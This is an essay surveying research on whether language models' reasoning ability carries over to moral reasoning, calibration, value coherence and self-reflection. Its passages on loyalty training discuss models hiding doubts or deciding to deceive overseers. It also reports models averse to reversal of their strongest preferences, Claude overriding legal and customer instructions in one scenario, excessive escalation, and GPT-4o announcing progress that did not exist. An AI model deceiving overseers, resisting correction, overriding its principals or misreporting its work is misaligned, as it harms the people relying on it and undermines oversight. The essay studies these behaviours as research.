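Bentham's Bulldog also describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman that depends on skill at reasoning about facts carrying over to values. Developers would train several very capable AIs to reason in different ways. One might rely on intuitions about particular cases, for example, while another favored simple theories. Developers would test the AIs on mathematics, science and forecasting, then put the moral questions to whichever did best. But that AI might owe its success to a strong preference for simplicity, which in ethics could lead it to conclude that only pleasure matters.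 If several things matter, an AI that did worse on the tests would have given better moral advice. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that facts and values may need different ways of reasoning, and that careful reflection might only make an agent's mistaken starting points more consistent.

Some people who discuss AI alignment distinguish weak from strong philosophical competence. Weak competence is skill at complex questions that have empirical answers nobody can yet test, such as whether a new type of AI would be safe to switch on. Strong competence covers all philosophical questions, including those about the nature of morality. AIs will probably acquire weak competence, because it is useful for many tasks and developers can select for it. Developers can give a system questions whose answers only they know, and keep the training methods that produce good results. They can't select for strong competence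 this way, because there are no agreed answers to grade against.

An agent needs only the weak kind of reasoning to work out what a client would want from a conference, because her eventual pleasure or disappointment will show whether it was right. General competence plausibly brings that skill. The agent may need the strong kind to work out whether it ought to want what she wants.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, distinguishes the capability to do philosophy in ways people would endorse from the disposition to do so. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the capability by default, because a system that is better than people at everything is also better at this. He worries more about the disposition. A superintelligence might know exactly how people would extend their idea of manipulation to a new kind of conversation, and still extend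 it differently when deciding what to say.

Carlsmith doubts that there is always one correct way to extend a concept. Our moral practices may not settle whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, and different people could develop those practices in different directions. Developers also get no empirical feedback in ethics. They can check a forecaster's past predictions against what happened, but a change in moral opinion doesn't show which opinion was right. Teaching an AI to do ethics as people do may therefore be more like raising it in a culture than teaching it physics. If so, the analogy with evolution is weaker, because general reasoning ability may explain only part of how people reach their moral views.

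### Do truths about value fit together?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that gaps and errors in training data needn't hold language models back, because there is "some relatively simple web of truth out there in the world". In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, the philosopher Queloz (2025) agrees that such a web would help, but argues that it may not extend to values.

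Truths form a web in this sense if they are consistent (none contradicts another) and coherent (some give reasons to believe others). Queloz borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in which a noughts-and-crosses grid contains a single x, in the left-hand square of the middle row. If a list of facts about the grid omits "the x is not in the right-hand column", a reader can infer it from the facts that the x isn't in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row. A model could fill gaps in its knowledge in the same way. It could also correct errors, as a detective does when a lie told by several witnesses eventually conflicts with something the detective knows to be true.

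Value pluralists think ethics differs from factual inquiry because there are several distinct values, some of which conflict by their nature, and no common unit or fixed ranking settles every conflict. Suppose a friend asks what you think of his bad novel. Honesty is a reason to tell him it's bad, and kindness is a reason not to. For a pluralist, both reasons are real, and deciding to tell him doesn't mean you've discovered that kindness never mattered. You may still regret hurting him and try to make up for it.

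A reasoner used to geography would handle this badly. If two sources disagree about whether Paris is west of Prague, one of them is wrong, and the reasoner should look for the mistake. If it treats a conflict between honesty and kindness the same way, it will reject something true. Queloz warns that researchers who filter moral statements for consistency can distort a model's picture of ethics in this way. Gaps are also harder to fill, because you can know that honesty should take priority in the case of the novel without knowing what to say to someone who is dying.

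Such a reasoner would also misunderstand its own uncertainty. If it treated every conflict between its values (like Dana's conflict between welfare and rights) as uncertainty about them, it could waste a lot of effort looking for an answer that doesn't exist.

Queloz's conclusion depends on pluralism, which many philosophers reject. Utilitarians think all values reduce to one, and some Kantians think real moral duties never conflict. Even if the pluralists are right, ethics has some structure. If a model condemns a lie told by Anna but excuses the same lie told by Ben in the same circumstances, it has made a mistake, and it can detect this without determining which verdict is right. Science may not form a single system either. Queloz discusses the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's view that science is a patchwork of models, each suited to its own area. He replies that truths within each field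 still largely fit together, and that all the fields describe one material world. It is an open question how much of this local order ethics has.

A model can also represent conflicts between values instead of removing them. Researchers trained a system called Value Kaleidoscope on about 218,000 examples of values, rights and duties in 31,000 situations. When someone describes a situation, it generates 100 considerations, discards the irrelevant and repeated ones, and scores the rest on relevance and on whether they support the act. Queloz agrees that this can remind people of considerations they had overlooked. But GPT-4 produced the training examples, so the relevance scores measure roughly how likely GPT-4 was to mention a value, not how much that value should matter to the person deciding.

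Queloz argues that nobody else can judge for a person what matters most to them. Someone choosing between careers in philosophy and consulting can ask an adviser to list every consideration, but she still has to decide which ones matter most to her. Queloz uses this to argue that people shouldn't hand their practical decisions to AI. If an AI has values of its own to work out, the argument seems to apply to the AI too. It would have to judge for itself what mattered most, however many facts it knew.

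People learn to make such judgements without a tidy system of moral truths, so someone who thinks the skill carries over can still say that AIs could learn the same way. Queloz allows that models may find other ways to go beyond their training data. His argument makes one route to moral knowledge less promising, but it doesn't rule out the others.

### Could training for loyalty suppress doubt?

Some writers on AI alignment expect training to interfere with philosophical competence even in models otherwise capable of it. Philosophers haven't settled what values are, so a careful thinker should give some credence to views on which serving human wishes is sometimes wrong. If moral realism is true, some duties may override those wishes. An AI's real values might also be the ones it would reach after long reflection, and these might not match anyone's. An AI that takes such possibilities seriously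 can't be certain it should always do what people intend.

Developers want AIs that reliably do what people intend. If an AI's doubts about whether it should do so affect its behaviour, training will tend to penalise that behaviour and may weaken the reasoning behind it. Training might lead the AI to believe that there are no moral truths for its instructions to violate, to keep its doubts but hide them, or to express uncertainty about ethics in general while never applying it to its own values.

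Ordinary training could easily produce a model that writes an excellent essay on moral uncertainty but never considers that its own aims might be mistaken. Suppose developers reward balanced answers when a user asks whether morality is objective, and immediate obedience when a user gives an order. A model can learn both habits without connecting them.

One reply is that a single system needn't do all of this. Developers could build one AI to research philosophical questions, another to use the results in planning on behalf of people and institutions, and simpler tools that follow instructions. The research system could doubt everything without disobeying anyone, because it would have no orders to follow. It isn't clear whether the conflict would return in the planning system, which has to both act on philosophical conclusions and serve people.

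Doubt can also give an agent a reason to obey people, as it did for the robot in the off-switch game. An AI that is unsure about ethics might similarly defer to people while it learns more, though a much more capable AI might stop trusting their judgement.

Developers could try to penalise dangerous acts without penalising doubts. Carlsmith notes that it takes no subtle philosophy to recognise that an AI shouldn't kill people or lie about its motives. But he adds that an AI committed to honesty might reflect on that commitment, decide it is misguided and start deceiving people. Developers who fear this have a reason to discourage the reflection as well as the deception, so the pressure these writers worry about exists, though its size is unknown.

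### Scores on moral reasoning

If skill with facts carries over, models that are better at mathematics and programming should tend to be better at moral reasoning. *MoReBench* (2025) tested this by comparing frontier models' scores on moral dilemmas with their scores in mathematics, programming and general reasoning, and with user ratings. None of these strongly predicted the moral scores. On average, the models met 85.1% of the marking criteria about avoiding harmful outcomes but only 64.9% of those about the logical process of their reasoning.

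*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) re-examines these results and finds that the scores were low partly because of how the marking criteria were worded and what they covered. A model gets no credit for a good point that the criteria omit. The paper concludes that current models can identify the morally relevant facts in a structured dilemma, weigh them and give a reasonable analysis, though they may still fail in messier situations where they have to notice for themselves what matters.

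Flawed marking would also tend to hide any link between moral reasoning and other skills. The comparison covered only frontier models, so a link that would be obvious between a very weak model and a very strong one may not have shown up. The low correlations are therefore weaker evidence against carry-over than they first appear.

### Looking for doubt inside a model

A model might write a sensible analysis of a dilemma without detecting that the dilemma was unusual. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) studied six models with between 4 and 72 billion parameters. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a label from a model's internal activity. They trained separate probes to judge scenarios about duties, consequences, character, fairness and everyday moral sense.

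The probes worked well on the kind of scenario they were trained on. In Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy reached about 95% for character and 84% for consequences. Xu and colleagues then tested each probe on the other kinds. The probe for duties got 67% of the character scenarios right, and the probe for everyday moral sense got 51% of the fairness scenarios right, where guessing would get about half. The probes stayed highly confident even when their accuracy was this low. This happened in models of every size, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the models show "no reliable uncertainty signal" when they apply ethical frameworks to unfamiliar scenarios.

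But the scenarios were unfamiliar to the probes and not necessarily to the models, so a probe could be confidently wrong even if the model was not. Xu and colleagues say that they measured the probes' calibration rather than the models' uncertainty directly. In later checks, rewording a scenario often changed a probe's prediction, so the probes were partly responding to the style of the test questions. Pushing a model's internal activity in the direction a probe had identified changed whether the model preferred answer A or B, but didn't make its moral judgements more accurate. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether the models had doubts.

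Another part of it comes closer to that question. Xu and colleagues looked for scenarios where the probes for duties and consequences confidently disagreed. If the two probes give probabilities p and q, the conflict score is

|p − q| × min(2|p − 0.5|, 2|q − 0.5|).

With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.10, the score is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. With 0.95 and 0.45, it is only 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, because the second probe's probability is close to 0.5.

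Xu and colleagues asked each of three models for ten answers to every selected scenario and measured how much the answers varied. Answers varied more when conflict scores were higher, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.36. So something in a model's internal activity may partly track how hard a moral question is for it. But a correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation, and they hadn't ruled out that confusing wording caused both the conflict and the varied answers.

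### Why frequent escalation can go with poor calibration

An agent can show doubt by escalating, or handing a decision to a human instead of acting on its own answer. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave models dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a driverless car should save in an unavoidable accident. A model first predicted the human choice, then decided whether to act on its prediction or escalate. In some trials, it also got a hint from a simple statistical model and a figure for the hint's accuracy.

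| Model | Escalated with hint | Escalated without hint | Correct with hint | Correct without hint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 24B | 98.2% | 100.0% | 70.2% | 68.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.7% | 99.9% | 67.5% | 71.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.5% | 93.5% | 65.1% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 93.4% | 91.3% | 70.4% | 69.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.0% | 94.6% | 65.8% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.3% | 70.6% | 61.2% | 52.1% |

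DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju interpret the high escalation rates as appropriate uncertainty about questions with no objectively correct answer. But a model's escalation rate depends on both its estimated chance of being right and its threshold, which is how high that estimate must be for it to act without asking a human. If asking carries a penalty of c and a wrong decision a penalty of w, a well-calibrated agent should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − c/w. If a mistake is four times as bad as asking, the threshold should be 75%.

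A model that estimates its accuracy at 97% but acts only when it is at least 99% sure will escalate everything. It might seem humble even if it is right only 75% of the time. Mixtral 8x7B behaved roughly this way. On four everyday tasks, such as predicting loan approvals and hotel cancellations, its behaviour implied that it estimated its own accuracy at 97%, while the models' actual average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. Yet the researchers estimated that it was cautious enough to escalate more than half the time even with perfect accuracy.

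Escalation was also unrelated to accuracy on the dilemmas. Without the hint, Mixtral's accuracy dropped from 65.1% to 39.5%, worse than chance, but it escalated slightly less often. Llama 3.3 70B escalated almost every dilemma, but it was also extremely cautious on the everyday tasks, so its caution may have had little to do with ethics. Qwen3.5-9B shows stronger signs of being especially cautious about dilemmas. On the everyday tasks, it escalated about half the time when accuracy was 56%, and less often when accuracy was higher. It escalated 68.3% of the dilemmas, even though its accuracy on them was 61.2%.

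A model's confidence can also be accurate on average but wrong for particular types of case. GPT-5-mini, which a content filter kept out of the Moral Machine test, estimated its accuracy on the everyday tasks at 80%, close to its true 78%. But its estimate was up to 38 points too low for some types of loan application and up to 27 points too high for some types of online comment.

Suppose an agent faces 100 decisions. It would be right 90% of the time on half of them and 60% on the other half. A mistake costs $4 and escalating a decision costs $1. If the agent escalates only the harder half, the expected cost is 50 × 0.1 × $4 + 50 × $1 = $70. If it never escalates, the expected cost is 50 × 0.1 × $4 + 50 × 0.4 × $4 = $100. Escalating everything, or a random half, also has an expected cost of $100. So escalation saves money here only if the agent can tell which decisions it is likely to get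 wrong.

Agents can learn part of this skill. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to read its accuracy from the hint, work out the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of asking. The training tasks covered hotel bookings, loans and online comments, and the model then made the right decision every time on a new task about films. When they removed the hint, the model made up an accuracy figure, usually too high, and did the arithmetic correctly with that figure. At a cost ratio of four, it then made the right decision only 48 to 68% of the time. The model could apply the arithmetic to a new subject but hadn't learned to estimate its own accuracy, which an agent that doubts its own values would have to do.

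The Moral Machine test also asked models to predict what people had chosen, so an answer was correct if it matched the survey. A model could be sure which group most people would save and still doubt that they were right, or the reverse. The test therefore mainly measures uncertainty about other people's values.

### The same dilemma in different words

Testing a model's own moral decisions is difficult when people disagree about the right answer. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, avoid this by testing whether a model's decisions follow any coherent policy at all. They require four things:

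- Rewording a dilemma shouldn't change the decision (stability).
- If the stakes rise steadily, the model may change its decision but shouldn't swing back and forth (monotonicity).
- The model should decide the same way nearly every time it faces the same case (decisiveness).
- When everyone affected prefers one option and those in charge permit it, the model should choose it (Pareto viability).

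Nine models each acted as an agent in three invented workplaces. In one, the agent could intervene in a chemical leak or wait for the legal review its instructions required. In another, it could recommend an expensive upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it could tell a bank's prospective customer how the bank used personal data or just send a link to the privacy policy. Each model faced each dilemma in five wordings at five levels of stakes, with 100 trials of each combination. Including versions with a clear right answer, each model made 10,500 decisions.

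To measure decisiveness, Libert and colleagues take the share p of trials in which the model performs a given act, compute 1 − 4p(1 − p), and average the result over the levels of stakes. A model that acts half the time scores 0, one that acts 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that always or never acts scores 1. The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four measures, so a zero on any of them gives zero overall. The table shows five of the models and, for each, the largest change in any decision rate caused by rewording alone.

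| Model | Chemical leak | Bank | Upgrade | Average | Largest change from rewording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 88 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 99 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 73 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 77 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 97 points |

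No model met all four conditions in all three scenarios. Monotonicity was usually high, and some models responded sensibly to the stakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the cheapest upgrade in 96% of trials and the most expensive in 2%. But in the bank scenario, six of the nine models scored below 0.2 for decisiveness, meaning they often made opposite choices in identical cases.

Libert and colleagues count both consistent action and consistent deferral to a human as decisive, so a model that always waits for approval can get a perfect score for decisiveness without expressing or feeling any doubt, or considering whether it might be wrong. An agent that handled moral uncertainty well could also get a perfect score by asking for help in the same cases every time. Choosing at random is a poor way to handle uncertainty when the agent can ask for help, though it does little harm if the two options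 are about equally good.

That excuse doesn't apply to the versions with a clear right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured openness so strongly that it insisted on giving the bank customer specific details, even after the legal team had warned that the documents contained errors and the customer had said a link would be fine. Mistral Large 2512 and GLM 5.1 were erratic in the original dilemma and often failed to recognise that the new information had resolved it. GPT-5.4 always chose correctly in the resolved bank cases, although it was unreliable when the right answer was unclear.

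Libert and colleagues didn't test a matching set of factual decisions, so their results don't show that models are less stable about values than about facts. Rewording also changes how models perform on ordinary tests of ability. The averages come from only three scripted scenarios, so they are a rough guide at best.

The differences between scenarios are harder to reconcile with a general skill at moral decisions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 in the chemical leak scenario and 0.21 in the bank scenario, though its underlying abilities were the same in both. Libert and colleagues offer two explanations. A model may have a coherent policy that competing training objectives and irrelevant wording partly hide, in which case better training could bring it out. Or it may have no underlying policy, only decisions that depend on the wording. In that case, improving its reasoning about facts wouldn't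 reveal settled values, because it would have none.

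## Do language models reflect on their own values, and does this grow with capability?

A language model with no settled values would have little to reflect on. One way to look for settled values is to have a model choose between many pairs of outcomes and check whether its choices fit together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and looked for the numbers that best predicted the model's choices through the formula

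P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ).

Φ turns the number in brackets into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes about 84%.

The formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer cyclic preferences, where a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three options formed such a cycle. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

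### Choices that fit together, and choices that generalise

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices. They think real values should also carry over to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should still prefer A when A gets better.

They took statements from the earlier study and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, forming seven-rung "ladders". For instance, a ladder about free speech might run from a country that jails every critic of the government to one that protects all peaceful protest. After checks, they kept 100 ladders. Each model then compared every rung with 30 statements from outside the ladder, 20 times each.

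Suppose a model compares each of the seven rungs with the same outside statement 20 times, and chooses the rungs, from worst to best, 2, 4, 7, 10, 9, 15 and 18 times. This curve fails because the model chose the fifth rung less often than the fourth, even though the fifth is better. If it had chosen the fifth rung 10 times, the curve would have passed. A model's "strict monotonicity" is the share of its 3,000 curves that never fall. The table shows some of the scores, with and without written reasoning before the answer.

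| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Mini is smaller than the standard GPT-5.4 but beat it both times, so coherence didn't simply rise with size. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models, and it helped Nano the most. When GPT-5.4 compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, it chose the better one 99% of the time, even without reasoning, so the failures don't come from confusion about which rung is better.

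The measure is harsh because a single stray answer out of 20 can make a curve fail. But it is lenient toward flat curves, so a model that always picks the rung, or never does, passes even if it ignores the differences between rungs. Opus 4.6 has unusually flat curves on average, so this leniency may partly explain its high score.

Coherence also depended on the subject. Without reasoning, the models averaged 68% on ladders about life and species, but 40% on religion and 38% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that people disagree more about the last two subjects and that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data.

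### Preferences that don't motivate

Even a coherent ranking may not amount to a set of goals, since a goal is something an agent pursues. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. The utilities they fitted to seven models' choices predicted new choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. They then gave the models four kinds of writing task, including essays and translations, and framed each as a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that ranked either high or low in that model's preferences.

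Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, about what chance would give. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear improvement. A direct appeal to try hard produced better work in 25 of the 28, so the models did have room to improve.

A conscientious translator might do equally good work for any charity, so this result doesn't prove that the models' preferences are empty. But it weakens the inference from "the model ranks this outcome highly" to "the model is trying to bring it about". When the sponsor promised to fund a harmful cause, though, judges preferred the resulting work to work with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman had picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so deliberately trained values may influence behaviour more than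 the rankings that emerge from forced choices.

### Stable answers without settled attitudes

A model can also give stable answers because it has a reliable method of calculation. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure payment of 5 to 15 tokens, and looked for the payment at which each model switched from the gamble to the sure payment. A risk-neutral model, which chooses by average payoff alone, will switch at about 10 tokens, while a model that avoids risk will switch at a lower payment.

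GPT-4.1 switched to the sure payment at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. The last figure is as close to risk neutrality as the test could measure, because a model that takes the sure payment as soon as it reaches 10 tokens gets a switching point of 9.5, halfway between 9 and 10. Over the same generations, rewording or reordering the question had less effect on the models' choices. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are more stable because they calculate the expected value, which is the same however the question is phrased. As evidence, older models were closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the options together or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier.

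Greater capability doesn't always make a model's switching point more stable. Claude Opus 5's switching point varied by about 0.31 tokens between repeated runs, compared with 0.03 or less for three other leading models, and it moved by up to 1.46 tokens depending on whether the options appeared together. The model was also more cautious with a person's tokens than with its own.

The researchers also used realistic scenarios. In some, a bad result meant only less revenue or less autonomy, and nothing specified whether the model should maximise the figure or hold back. Changes in wording moved the switching point by 0.15 to 0.24 on a standardised scale. In others, a bad result triggered a stated disaster, such as the authorities seizing a bank, and the switching point moved by only 0.01 to 0.06. Mikaelson and colleagues think that in the first kind of scenario the model decides afresh each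 time which principle applies. An agent might behave this way if its goal were underspecified and it didn't recognise that, though the test required a choice and gave the model little opportunity to ask.

### Do models reconsider their priorities?

Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, tested an idea close to Herd's argument about agents that follow their subgoals upwards. Ideally, an agent rethinks its plan exactly when doing so would change what it does next. An agent that applied this rule to all its goals would also reconsider its highest ones, and might abandon some of them as a result.

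In one experiment, researchers told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to start solving quadratic equations by factoring, although the equations needed the quadratic formula. They then showed each model its own written working up to various points and asked whether it should change its approach. GPT-4 recommended a change increasingly often just before the point where it had switched methods. GPT-3.5 showed no such pattern.

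In another experiment, the models played the card game Dominion and chose which card they would rather have from every pair in a set of six. The researchers looked for cycles in these preferences and asked the models whether they wanted to remove them. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5. It also chose to remove them every time, whether it was asked about removing or keeping them, while GPT-3.5 sometimes kept them.

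Lucassen and colleagues conclude that stepping back and "preference instability" both increase with capability. Here, instability means willingness to change a preference after examining it. GPT-4 was more willing to do this, even though its preferences were more consistent.

This evidence is early and limited. It compares only two models, both now long out of date, and their answers were quite different depending on how the prompt asked about a change of approach. The models were also reconsidering instrumental goals. Factoring is a way to solve an equation and a card is a way to win a game, so neither model had to ask whether solving or winning was worthwhile.

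The finding about cycles has held up on a larger sample. Mazeika and colleagues found that cycles became rarer with scale across their 23 models. But they also found that larger models tended to be more averse to having their strongest preferences reversed. They tested this by describing futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asking the model to compare those futures with others. The models only answered questions and did nothing to resist a change. The two results are compatible, because an agent can be willing to resolve contradictions among its minor preferences and still want to protect its strongest ones.

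### Can models tell what drives their choices?

Reflection is of little use to a model that can't find out what its values are. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predict their own behaviour badly. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested this ability with nine kinds of question, such as whether an edit to a prompt would change the model's answer. A model whose answer changes after only 5% of edits can score 95% by always saying "no change", so they measured how much each model outscored a simple rule like this.

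The 18 models had some skill at predicting their own behavior, but their ranking varied from task to task and didn't follow general ability. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a simple arithmetic problem. Adding a short misleading statement to the prompt changed GPT-5.5's answer to 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini's in all ten, though both had predicted that it would make no difference. Training improved such predictions in three families of models, but Zeng and colleagues think the models may have learned more about how language models behave in general without gaining any special access to themselves.

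Other experiments test whether a model can describe the preferences behind its choices. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) had versions of GPT-4o make decisions for fictional characters, for example which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. The researchers worked out from the choices how much weight the model gave each feature, then asked it to report those weights. The correlation between the reported and calculated weights was 0.46, and it rose to 0.71 after the model was trained to make such reports for other characters. For the smaller GPT-4o mini, it rose from 0.40 to 0.70.

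Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that models can learn to accurately report the weights behind their choices without being trained to report them. They gave each of 100 characters random weights on five features, so that Gregor Samsa, say, might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and little about its price. They then trained models only on the characters' choices. Early in training, a model with 32 billion parameters already chose well. The weights implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but only 0.25 with the weights it reported. With further training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

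When Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of several sizes, all of them learned to choose well, but only the largest began to report their new preferences accurately. A model with 14 billion parameters failed at this when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, which process text one after another, but it did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. The researchers suggest that a model can describe a preference only if it is stored in a layer early enough for the model's existing mechanisms for putting things into words to use it. A model may therefore be large enough to report its preferences and still fail because of where training stored them.

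In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that current experiments show introspection in a strong sense. For that, they require that a model's report depend on something an observer couldn't infer from the input, and that the model represent its internal states as internal states. For example, a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number exceeds a threshold might always be right without monitoring itself in any interesting way.

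One study re-examined experiments in which models had seemed to detect researchers tampering with their internal activity. It added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four models often reported tampering in these trials too, even after instructions that explained the difference. This suggests that the models detected something unusual without knowing where it came from.

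An agent could work out its values without introspection in this strong sense by studying its past choices as an outsider would. But it would need a good record of those choices, and the low self-prediction scores suggest that models don't yet do this well unaided. The accurate reports in these experiments also concern the tastes of invented characters, which are simpler than whatever a model itself might value.

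### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model began with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopted or rejected it. The model repeated this until it declared itself finished or reached a limit, usually 20 rounds.

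Each model did nine runs, for a total of 54. In three of them, the model could choose what to do. In another three, it had to make itself happier, and in the last three it had to make itself better, using its own definition of "better".

Stroganov later checked whether the changes in the "better" runs were improvements. The model answered one of its own test questions under both the old and new prompts, then judged the two answers without being told which prompt had produced which. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and if its verdict changed, the pair counted as having no clear difference. The last column of the table comes from a separate analysis of the values the prompts expressed.

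| Model | Runs it ended itself | Drafts rejected | New answer better / old better / no clear difference | Runs that embraced uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 71.6% | 7 / 1 / 2 | 6 to 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68.2% | 4 / 3 / 1 | 6 to 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 15.8% | 3 / 8 / 7 | 6 to 9 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18.1% | 4 / 4 / 12 | 1 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 43.8% | not tested | 1 |
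| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 3.6% | 0 / 0 / 20 | 1 |

Some models stopped much sooner than others. Claude Opus usually finished within three rounds, while one GPT-4o run still hadn't stopped when Stroganov had let it continue for 101. GPT-4o kept replacing words like "Enhanced" with words like "Unbounded" and announcing major progress, but its answers never became noticeably better or worse. Grok-4 added the words "health literacy" to one of its prompts and described the result as "a genuine step forward".

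Frequent revision therefore isn't a sign of careful reflection. When Gemini had to make itself happier, it invented a series of characters, each criticising the last. It replaced the Weaver with the Gardener, arguing that a tapestry is dead and cannot grow, then brought the Weaver back a few rounds later. Claude Opus changed much less but questioned its changes more. In several runs it asked, "Am I improving things, or rearranging deck chairs?" But in the 631 notes from the "better" runs, no model considered that a good test result might be luck. Opus's success in the later check came mostly from its first prompts, which Stroganov compared with having no prompt. The few later changes by the two Claude models were as likely to make things worse as better.

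Stroganov used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to split the first and last prompts of each run into statements and label the values in them. A value counted only if the prompt embraced it as good, rather than just stating a rule. Honesty, clarity and curiosity each appeared in at least five of the nine runs for every model. Acknowledging uncertainty appeared in six to nine runs for each Claude model and for GPT-5.1, but in only one run each for GPT-4o, Grok-4 and Gemini-3 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the models studied, which may have affected what counted as embracing uncertainty.

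Most importantly, this uncertainty is seldom clearly about values. In one finished prompt, Claude Opus instructed the model to be honest about the limits of its knowledge and to say "I don't know" when that was true. A person could follow this advice fully and still feel certain about every moral question. In another prompt, Claude instructed the model to accept open questions about its own nature. That is closer to the subject, but the prompt doesn't cover whether honesty or helpfulness is the right thing to value.

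The process seems mostly to have brought out values the models already had. The values they shared appeared in the first prompts. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values in ordinary conversation, with no chance to revise, and found that each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than the other models' answers. The margins were small, partly because the vocabulary used for the comparison was coarse.

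What the models wrote about themselves also varied with their instructions. On average, 99% of the prompts in the "better" runs mentioned the user, but only 31% did when the models had to make themselves happier. These results are exploratory, since each combination of model and task had three runs. They also measure what the prompts contain, and a model may not act on a value it has written down. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to check this. A model first rates which of ten values it should encourage in its advice to someone, then gives the advice, once immediately and once after structured reasoning. Researchers can then compare the values in the advice with those the model said it would encourage. A similar test could show whether a Claude model with "acknowledge uncertainty" in its prompt behaves differently from a Grok model without it.

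### Training or competence?

General competence doesn't explain Stroganov's pattern well. GPT-4o is older and weaker than the others, but Gemini-3 Pro came out around the same time as GPT-5.1 and the two Claude models, and uncertainty appeared in only one of its nine runs. Developers' training choices are a more natural explanation.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which it uses in training and which explains how Claude should act and why. Anthropic asks Claude in this document to approach moral questions with the rigour and humility it would bring to open factual ones, and to aim for calibrated uncertainty across different ethical views. Anthropic also acknowledges that training may have given Claude mistaken or flawed values, so it asks Claude for now to prioritise not undermining appropriate human oversight, even over its own ethical judgement. A model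 trained on such a document could easily describe itself as uncertain without having reached that view by examining its values.

The dates complicate this explanation, because Anthropic released both of Stroganov's Claude models in late 2025, before it published the constitution. Earlier guidance may have had a similar effect. GPT-5.1, from a different developer, showed the same trait, so the cause can't be entirely specific to Anthropic.

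Character training may affect a model's behaviour only in some contexts. It probably covers tasks similar to writing a self-description, so trained humility would be most likely to appear there. The same model might show no doubt about its goals halfway through a long programming task.

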